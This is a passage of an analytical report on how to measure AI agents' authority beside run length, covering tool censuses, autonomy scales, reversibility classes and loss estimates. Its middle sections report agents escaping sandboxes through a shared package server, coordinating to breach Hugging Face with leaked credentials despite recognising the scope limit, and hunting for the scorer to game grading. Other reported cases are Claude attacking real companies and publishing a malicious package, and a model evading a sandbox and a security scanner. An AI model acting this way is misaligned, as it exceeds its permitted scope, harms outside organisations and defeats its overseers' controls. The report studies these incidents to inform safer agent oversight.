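To check the model's labels, fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether an environment was constrained or general.

The researchers also measured how far the people agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

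κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.7 for the three classes but only 0.3 for the type of environment. If raters used two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.3 would mean they agreed 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

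The rise in action tools is therefore better supported than the rise in general environments, which was smaller and depends on a distinction that even specialists draw inconsistently. Random labelling errors at a steady rate would tend to hide a trend rather than create one. But errors may not average out, because downloads are concentrated in a few servers. On npm, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so one wrong label on a very popular server could shift the overall result.

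### Why autonomy needs a separate measure

The researchers separate an agent's action space, which its tools determine, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone configures the system around those tools. They measured only the action space and left autonomy to future work. NIST makes a similar distinction, listing autonomy, access to outside resources and the reversibility of actions under separate approaches to classifying tools.

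Run length and action space can change independently, as agency and autonomy can in Feng and colleagues' distinction, so neither can be used to measure the other. A company that drops an approval prompt may lengthen its agent's runs without changing the action space, while adding a tool for paying suppliers enlarges the action space even if the runs stay the same length.

The separation is less clear in practice because configuration can also change which actions an agent can take. Claude Code's users can block particular tools, and a sandbox can keep a file-editing tool from changing anything outside one folder. An agent that can run any code can also do things it has no specific tool for. A list of tools is therefore only a starting point for working out what an agent can affect, but it is more informative than how long the agent ran.

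### From a download to an action

A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. The researchers had no record of individual tool calls, so they counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If server i has dᵢ downloads and nᵢ tools, of which aᵢ are action tools, the action share is

Σ dᵢaᵢ / Σ dᵢnᵢ

This formula gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose users download a browser server 100 times and a database server 900 times. The browser server has 20 tools, 15 of which act, while the database server has two tools that only read. The formula gives an action share of 39%, even though only one download in ten was of a server that can act. If browser servers tend to offer many separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, their popularity could raise the published share by more than agents' behaviour changed.

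Download counts can also overrepresent disposable environments. A company that runs 2,000 agent sessions, each in a new container that installs a browser tool, may add 2,000 downloads, while a developer who installs the same tool once on a laptop full of company passwords adds one. The figures leave out many remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, some of which open real company documents. The researchers warn that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. They compared their figures with use counts from Smithery and found a modest bias towards developers, with IT tools making up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery.

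Even a perfect count of calls wouldn't show what the calls affected. A file-editing tool gets the same label whether it changes a note in a scratch folder or the settings of a live server. Publishing or installing a tool also doesn't mean that a user has permitted every action it makes possible.

The environment label also doesn't establish how much authority an agent has. In their instructions to the model, the researchers gave an internal database as an example of a constrained environment and general file system access as an example of an unconstrained one. By that standard, an agent with the password to a company's customer records works in a constrained environment, while Carlini's agents, which could change any file in a disposable container, worked in an unconstrained one.

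UK AISI is concerned that agents increasingly take consequential actions on the open web or by controlling a whole computer, not through restricted APIs. This is a reasonable concern about attackers, who can plant instructions on a web page for an agent to read. But the PocketOS agent did its damage through an API. It also found the token by reading a file, which would count as perception, so a tool that changes nothing can still expand what an agent can do.

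The PocketOS deletion might not have appeared in the census, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway's API. Coding agents also have built-in ways to edit files and run commands, and companies build private tools that researchers can't see.

### Stakes by occupation

Jaques's time-span of discretion rated a job by how long poor judgement could go unnoticed. Rating a tool by an occupation's stakes has the advantage of giving weight to serious mistakes even when they show up quickly, as air traffic controllers' do. Controllers average 4.82 out of 5 on O\*NET's question, or about 96 on the converted scale, according to Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results* (2026), an unofficial page that republishes O\*NET data.

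Other ratings are harder to accept as a guide to an agent's actions. Bicycle repairers score 4.79, slightly above chief executives at 4.75. Software developers score 2.55, which converts to 39 and puts them in the low-stakes band, while the researchers place computer systems administrators in the medium band. A tool that edits configuration files could belong to either occupation, so its stakes rating would depend on which occupation the model chose. The matching is least reliable at this level of detail, and two AI models agreed on it less than 70% of the time. The average occupation scores about 70 on the converted scale, so a "medium stakes" rating indicates little more than that an occupation is typical.

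Another O\*NET question may be more suitable. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error* records it as how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that was "not easily correctable". This is closer to what an engineer means by consequence, but it takes for granted that the mistake is hard to correct and doesn't measure how often that is true. The answer also describes a whole occupation, whereas Anthropic's risk scores, though rough, applied to individual tool calls.

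### Connecting tools to runs

To link data like these to run lengths, researchers would need a record of each tool call that identifies its run, and the run's start and stop times. They would also need to know which file, account or server each call affected, what the credential allowed, and whether the user's settings permitted the call or a person approved it. Anthropic's API data lacked the run identifier.

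No single company necessarily has all of this information. Anthropic can see when a turn in Claude Code begins and ends, and Railway can see which volume a command deletes. If the agent's software attached the same run identifier to every outgoing call, and services logged it, the two companies could match their records without sharing the contents of the conversation.

The researchers suggest that future work follow agents' actions on outside services and divide action tools further by duration, reversibility and consequence. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents begin writing their own tools during a run, as the researchers expect they might, those tools may never appear on a public site, and researchers may have to rely more on records of tool calls.

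## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents meant to be isolated

An agent's tools and sandbox settings show what its operator expects it to be able to change, but the operator can be badly wrong. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents on a security test in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents formally had almost no authority outside the test, so this is the strongest case against assuming that a sandboxed run has low authority.

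OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report that the company published the same day, 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account alongside them, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

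### What OpenAI meant the agents to touch

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agent and the program run in separate containers. Each agent was meant to work only within those two containers and had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability.

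OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. The agents could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network.

The package server was the weak point in this arrangement. All the agents shared it, and it had its own internet connection for fetching packages. It also had previously unknown flaws that let an agent make it do more than deliver packages. Someone who inspected only an agent's container would have found no way out. To find this one, they would have had to list everything the container could contact, notice that the server was online, and ask whether an agent could make it do anything else.

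Many of the tasks also had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, so they rarely gave up.

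### What they reached

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Within about a day, some had reached the internet, and one had left a message on the package server asking other agents for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on that server.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the public internet and posted them for the other agents. The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems the next day, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

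| System | What OpenAI intended | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | No direct access | Public websites and other companies' services |
| Other agents | No contact | About 1,200 agents sharing messages and files |
| Package server | Installing software | Administrator access |
| Hugging Face | Nothing | 41 production workers, full control of at least one machine, four private code repositories and some private data |
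| OpenAI's research infrastructure | The agents' own containers | Administrator access to a cluster on 19 July |

The agents could have done more damage. They changed code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed merging the change into the main version, but the proposal was closed and the change didn't reach the live product. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

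The attack also did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had the correct flag, which they had worked out without solving the task, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have submitted the flag days earlier and passed.

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and arguably unauthorised, but said it would continue because its goal was to find a solution. Others refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% joined the attack, out of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before it began. A firmer boundary would probably have helped more than clearer instructions, since so many agents carried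 on after correctly identifying the limit.

### How long the agents ran

OpenAI withheld the agents' exact budgets, but many of the agents ran for several days. The earliest transcripts begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. A large group of agents stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. An agent that worked for that whole period ran for about 100 hours.

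Other agents had run for much less time when they joined the attack. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the message board during the attack quickly joined in. An agent launched on 11 July that stopped with the large group had worked for at most a little over a day.

The 700 attackers were also a small part of the test. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", 3.5% of them took part in the attack. Nobody has published how long the other agents ran, so readers can't tell how many long runs stayed within their scope.

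Hugging Face reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach adds up the company's daily totals to 17,613, an average of only about 25 for each of the 700 agents. This total leaves out most of what the agents did elsewhere.

### When OpenAI noticed, and what it cost

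OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to ExploitGym agents using the package server in the same way, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. Investigators found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

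Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The description is fair, although the people leading the July response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the server without understanding how the agents were using it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems, an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure prompted the investigation that exposed them. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

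Anthropic argued in its February usage study that people needn't approve every action if someone can monitor an agent and step in. In this test, the agents worked for days and wrote down their plans, so a person reading along would have had plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI didn't run its reasoning monitors on the evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight about this incident.

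OpenAI hasn't said how much the incident cost. It shut down the research model and paused some training of models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their analysis alone used about $400,000 of computing credits.

Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had to contain the attack and replace credentials. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI's intent may matter to a court, but it didn't reduce the work Hugging Face had to do.

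### Anthropic's open test environments

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own security evaluations for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the production systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company.

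In this case, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left internet access available, according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026). Claude came across real systems, took them for part of the exercise and broke into them using basic techniques. It attacked one company because the company's name happened to match that of the exercise's fictional target.

In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious Python package to PyPI. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* reports that a security company installed it. A BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) says the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it.

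The earliest break-in happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, notes that Anthropic found the break-ins by reading its own transcripts. He says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's case. His description fits Anthropic's case even better, because Claude had no barrier to get past.

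The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. That rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent with an open network attacks a real system, because the reviewed runs include every one in which Claude could have got online, and in many of them it may never have looked beyond the exercise.

### A public post against instructions

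A smaller incident offers better evidence about run length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request on GitHub.

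The sandbox should have blocked the post. The model spent an hour looking for a way around it and found one, whereas earlier models had given up.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm because the method was useful and benign. If the post had contained a customer's data, closing it just as quickly would not have undone the disclosure.

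In another case, the same model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This addresses a weakness of ordinary approval prompts, since a person who approves ten reasonable steps may never see their combined effect.

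OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which timed out before it had any effect.

### The chance of leaving scope over a long run

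OpenAI argues in the same post that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. On this view, a longer run is riskier even if the agent's tools and permissions stay the same.

Suppose each action has a small chance p of leaving the intended scope, whatever happened before it. An agent then stays within scope on any one action with probability 1 − p, and on all of n actions with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it leaves at least once is

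1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.1% over 100 actions and about 18% over 20,000. At six actions a minute, the shorter run takes 17 minutes and the longer one a little over two days. The chance passes 50% at about 69,000 actions.

In the formula, the risk depends on the total number of actions, not on how many hours the work takes or which agent does it. If 200 agents take 100 actions each, the chance that at least one leaves its scope is the same 18%. An operator who splits a two-day job into 200 short runs would look more cautious in a ranking by run length but face the same risk. With 20,000 agents taking 100 actions each, at least one would almost certainly leave its scope.

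Setting n to the 17,613 actions Hugging Face recorded would give a chance of 16%, but would be wrong because those actions were part of the attack and so came after the agents had left their scope. To estimate p, OpenAI would have to count all the actions its agents took in the test, including those by agents that never strayed, and it has not published that number.

### Why the actions aren't independent

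The risk of each action can rise during a run, but the formula assumes it stays the same regardless of earlier actions. OpenAI found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked on a task, and that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions. One agent's discovery also raised the risk from others, because once the credentials were on the message board, hundreds of agents could use them without finding any themselves.

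The formula can also overstate the danger, because risk may be concentrated in a few runs. An agent with a solvable task may have almost no reason to leave its scope, while one with an impossible task may keep trying until it leaves. If one run in 100 has a high risk and the others have none, making every run longer will add few new incidents. Anthropic's six affected runs were clustered in this way. They came from only three incidents, and all involved one partner's environment.

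These differences hardly show up in short runs. The table compares the basic formula with two invented alternatives.

| Assumption | 100 actions | 20,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has a risk of 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| One run in 100 has a risk of 1 in 1,000 per action, and the rest have none | 0.1% | 1% |
| The risk is 1 in 100,000 for the first 1,000 actions, then ten times higher | 0.1% | 85% |

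A company that tested agents for 100 actions at a time would measure about 0.1% in all three cases, and couldn't tell whether a two-day run had a 1% or an 85% chance of leaving its scope. The repeated-chance argument is therefore a good reason to test agents on runs as long as their actual work, but it is a poor way to predict the results.

The risk also depends heavily on how the operator sets up the agent. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products. If p fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, a run of 20,000 actions would have a 0.2% chance of leaving its scope, about the same as a run of 200 actions before the change.

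### What a boundary does to the argument

The main reply to the repeated-chance argument is that extra chances for error matter little when the agent's access is too limited for any mistake to do much harm. Carlini's agents took nearly 20,000 actions over the compiler project if they averaged only ten a session, yet when one killed its own loop, he lost little more than some of that agent's working time.

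This reply is convincing if an agent can't get out of its container, because another 20,000 actions won't change that. The agents in OpenAI's test could get out, so each additional attempt put Hugging Face at risk, not just a disposable container.

A longer run can also extend an agent's reach, because it gives the agent more time to find gaps in its sandbox. If OpenAI had stopped its long-horizon model after 30 minutes on the speedrun, the model wouldn't have reached GitHub. Operators therefore can't assume that a sandbox that has only held models that soon give up will hold one that keeps searching for an hour.

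### Length and wrong beliefs about reach

The length of the runs explains very little about Anthropic's incidents. The network was open from the start, so even a brief run could have reached a real company. Anthropic was wrong about which systems Claude could reach, and Claude also misunderstood which ones it was supposed to touch. Closing the network would have prevented all three break-ins, while a time limit might have stopped some of them.

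The length of the run mattered more in the speedrun, where the model succeeded after an hour at something earlier models had given up on. But its persistence would have achieved nothing if the sandbox had been as secure as OpenAI believed.

The Hugging Face attack provides the best evidence that the length of a run affects how agents behave. OpenAI allowed its agents different amounts of reasoning and found that agents allowed more were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. Because OpenAI set these allowances, the pattern can't be explained only by troublesome agents choosing to run longer. But the amount of reasoning is not the same as elapsed time, and a larger allowance mostly extends the runs of agents that can't finish their tasks. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from unsolvable tasks, and those runs would have ended sooner if the agents had been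 able to report the tasks as broken and stop.

The number of agents may have mattered as much as how long each one ran. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent gave its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so the work continued beyond the first agent's run.

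Shorter runs would not have removed the material that earlier agents left on the package server. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model used that material to regain administrator access. A table of run lengths would list these as new runs, although the agents were building on days of earlier work.

When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, it still misjudged what its agents could reach, even though it had just learned that they could take over the package server. It closed the routes it had found but kept the server as the agents' source of software, which was safe only if no other routes existed. After 20 July, it removed the server from the test environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. These changes reduced what an agent could reach from the start of a run, however long the run lasted.

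## What to record beside run length

OpenAI decided how long its agents could work on ExploitGym, but it was wrong about what they could reach. A reader who sees only a run length also needs to know how much authority the agent had, unless authority rises with independence so regularly that one scale can measure both. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

### One scale or several

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people rises steadily with an agent's autonomy, and that agents under meaningful human oversight balance risk and benefit better than fully autonomous ones. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) summarise this argument but prefer two scales.

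*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) proposes a single scale for permission, with five Allowed Autonomy Levels. At A1, a person calls the agent for one local task. At A3, the agent carries out a workflow under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step or some other protection. At A4, nobody approves individual actions, even irreversible ones, and at A5 the agent makes decisions across the organisation within policies people set beforehand. As the level rises, the work becomes broader in scope and less reversible.

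Zheng and colleagues base their short autonomy scale on human control for mostly practical reasons. Lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to apply it, and reviewers are more likely to use a short scale consistently. Levels based on human control also don't go out of date whenever a better model appears. Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability on a separate scale, which limits how much autonomy the company may allow but doesn't determine it.

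However, some of the runs described so far don't fit any one level. Carlini's agents worked without anyone approving their actions, as at A4, but they could affect little beyond some disposable containers, a repository and a bill. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task for a user, which sounds like A3, yet it deleted data that the user couldn't restore. Zheng and colleagues accept that a company may give an agent more freedom within a tightly limited scope. But someone who knows only the agent's level can't tell whether the company has done so.

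Safin and Balta keep Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency. The agency scale runs from a model that only works on text it receives to an agent that makes payments or final submissions. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a payment is equally hard to recover whether or not a manager approved it.

They also expect the two scales to move in opposite directions in a sensible deployment. People correct fewer of an agent's mistakes when they supervise it less, so the operator should give it less power to do damage. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot change official records. Another can update those records, but an official has to trigger every step. If operators follow this advice, the agents with the longest unsupervised runs will tend to have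 the narrowest access, the opposite of the order in Zheng and colleagues' levels.

Mitchell and colleagues could still be right that risk rises with autonomy. If two agents have the same access, the less supervised one is probably riskier. But we can't use that to compare an unsupervised agent that can only read public laws with a closely supervised one that can change official records.

Even two scales may be too few. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets separate limits on permissions, resources, autonomy, delegation and other aspects of authority. For two grants of authority A and B,

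A ⪯ B

means that A is no more permissive than B in any of these respects. Sometimes neither grant is below the other. Suppose one agent may pay any supplier up to $100, and another may pay a single supplier up to $10,000. A company can rank the two only by deciding whether the choice of supplier matters more than the amount, and a single score hides that decision.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, offer a compromise in which a company writes an "operating envelope" that lists what the agent may do and when it must ask for help, then summarises the agent's independence as a level. They draw on earlier governance work, including Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, which they describe as covering risk boundaries, human accountability, and technical and other measures.

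A single level that combines an agent's independence and access is probably adequate for deciding how senior a manager must be to approve a new agent. It is less useful beside a run length, because the reader wants to know whether the agent has more of one than the other, and a combined level can't show that.

A useful record also needs separate entries for scope, reversibility and consequence alongside Safin and Balta's agency scale. The scale ranks reading below making a reversible change, although a patient's diagnosis can't be made private again once the wrong person has read it. It puts payments of $5 and $5 million on the same level. Reversibility also depends on the system as well as the action, since Railway made the same deletion command reversible by adding an undo window.

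### Measuring scope

An operator can record part of an agent's scope before the run by listing the systems its credentials can write to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only tools. If the user connects the agent with an older type of token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

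Comparing the permissions an agent has with those it uses gives a simple measure of excess access. Such excess is common outside AI. Parkinson and colleagues cite one security vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These figures suggest what an agent may inherit when its operator reuses an existing account, though they don't describe agents themselves. The ratio can also make necessary access look wasteful, because permission to restore a backup may go unused for a year before it is needed.

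After the run, reviewers can use the log to calculate what share of the agent's calls changed anything outside its workspace. The count should include calls that send data out, even if they seem only to read. An agent that opens a web page can put private information in the address it requests, and whoever runs the site will receive it.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from two sets of tests and looked at 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. A rule that paused the agent only before writes would have caught 18. A rule that also paused the agent before it contacted an unapproved address, once it had read data, would have caught all 29. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the second rule needed 1,904 pauses, nine more than the first. The result comes from one model and a small group of attacks, and all 11 extra catches depended on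 treating web visits as possible leaks.

Parkinson and colleagues also propose a measure that combines access with time. Authority-time adds up the authority an agent holds above its normal baseline, multiplied by how long it holds it:

authority-time = Σ wᵢtᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a permission and tᵢ is the number of minutes the agent has it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. In their example, an agent fixing a faulty build reads the code for 12 minutes and has write permission for the last six. Its authority-time is 12 + 18 = 30. If it had taken both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 80.

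An eight-hour run that never needs more than its baseline permissions has an authority-time of zero, so authority-time separates long runs from powerful ones better than elapsed time does. But a company can also get a low score by including broad permissions in the baseline. A run with a low score can still do serious harm if the permission is dangerous enough, because an agent can disclose a secret or delete a database in seconds.

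The record should also show when the agent had each permission. Shajari describes a trading agent whose operator approves an order and puts it in a queue. Market conditions then change, and the operator lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. Unless the system checks again, it may carry out an order that the agent is no longer allowed to make. A list of permissions from the start of the run wouldn't show the lower limit.

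### How often agents use more access than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose narrow tools when they also have broad ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, they gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. For a question about a calendar, for instance, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one could also open emails and files. They counted the tasks in which an agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

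Six of the 11 models chose excess access in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Excess access is therefore not an inevitable result of using agents, although even the models with the lowest rates sometimes chose it.

The narrow tools sometimes failed for temporary reasons, such as a connection error, which made agents more likely to use a broad tool. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the agent at PocketOS looked for another token after a credential mismatch. Longer runs probably contain more such failures, so agents may use more access as a run goes on. But the test allowed only five turns, so it can't show what happens over several hours.

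Private data raises a related problem. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, compared the tools an agent called with the smallest set that could answer the user's request. If a customer asks for a bank balance, one tool is enough, but an agent may also retrieve the transaction history and card details. Their Scope Inflation Ratio is

number of tools called / number of tools needed

The average ratio ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request across the seven models. A low ratio isn't always good. DeepSeek-v3 also left out more of the necessary tools than any other model, so its ratio was low partly because it failed to do the task.

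The wording of the request affected unnecessary tool calls more than anything else Zhang and colleagues tested. Agents made almost no unnecessary calls when the request was precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed when it was vague. Some of the extra calls may have been welcome, because the researchers counted a call as necessary only if the user's literal words required it. For example, a customer who asks how their money is doing might also like to see their savings. Still, human reviewers judged most of the extra calls to be unwanted or neutral.

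These tests measure which tools agents choose, not how much access they have. An agent could get a perfect score on both while holding a token that gives access to a company's entire cloud account. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes AuthBench, which comes closer to measuring access by asking models to write the smallest set of permissions for a task.

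### Reversibility and the time to notice

To describe how reversible an action is, Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside |
| R1, restorable | The operator can put back the earlier state exactly |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost |
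| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation is possible |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has saved the full earlier state, the operator can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The deletion at PocketOS was closer to R3, because only Railway could restore the data.

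Waghmare and Sufi provisionally classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, placing 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. These are shares of tools, not of agents' actions, and AI helped write the labels. However, the classes do distinguish tools that edit a draft from tools that publish it, whereas UK AISI's census would count both as action tools.

Undoing an action can itself cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added a later change by someone else. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's edit but erased the later work in every case. A program that merged the versions kept both people's legitimate text when the edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. A mistake is therefore likely to become harder to undo safely the longer people keep working after it.

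Recovery may also cost much more when it goes badly than when it goes well. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines the cheapest route back and the worst case separately. If a recovery attempt can spend money, fail and leave the agent where it started, the worst-case cost may have no limit. A company that records only the price of a successful restore will understate this risk.

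Time limits matter as much as cost. Let D be the time from an error until someone notices, R the time from then until they finish undoing it, and W the undo window. The error is recoverable only if

D + R < W

A ten-second delay before sending an email is almost useless if a person needs a minute to spot a mistake. A 48-hour window is much better, but it can still close over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed.

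Run length affects this calculation directly when nobody checks an agent until it finishes. In a run of L hours, an error after s hours goes unnoticed for at least L − s hours. It is then recoverable only if

s > L + R − W

Suppose people review an agent's work only when the run ends, the undo window is 48 hours, and a restore takes two hours. They can undo any mistake from an eight-hour run, but in a 100-hour run they can't undo mistakes from the first 54 hours, even though the agent may have the same access in both. The operator could avoid this by checking the work once a day, without making the agent stop.

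Slow detection can also let losses build up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents working for a company that could tolerate $250,000 of losses. One safeguard stopped all the agents when observed losses reached that limit. Final losses were 1.03 times the limit when detection was instant and 2.2 times when it was delayed. The delay was as long as the burst of buying that caused the losses, so the safeguard often reacted after most of them had occurred.

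A stated undo window is also unproven until someone tests it. *Learning to Undo* (2025), a paper on training agents by trial and error, counts a step as reversible only if the earlier state returns before a deadline, and estimates how often this happens. A company could do the same with practice restores. If 19 out of 20 finish in time, it can record a 95% success rate instead of just calling the action reversible.

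### The largest plausible loss

To capture consequence, the company should record the largest plausible loss and who would bear it. The largest conceivable loss is less useful because people can imagine a disaster that starts with almost any action.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make "plausible" more exact by taking a high percentile of the possible losses after refunds and other recovery. In their simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, so a mistaken $50,000 order costs it $12,500 on average. Recovery is sometimes worse, so the company would record the 95th percentile loss, which is $26,000. The percentages are assumptions, and a real company would need evidence from its own refunds and failed recoveries.

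Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow a loss to be expressed as several numbers when money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure don't fit on one scale. A hospital might note that a mistake could expose 2,000 patients' records and close a clinic for a day. Combining these into a single sum would require judging what a patient's privacy is worth, and readers should be able to see that judgement.

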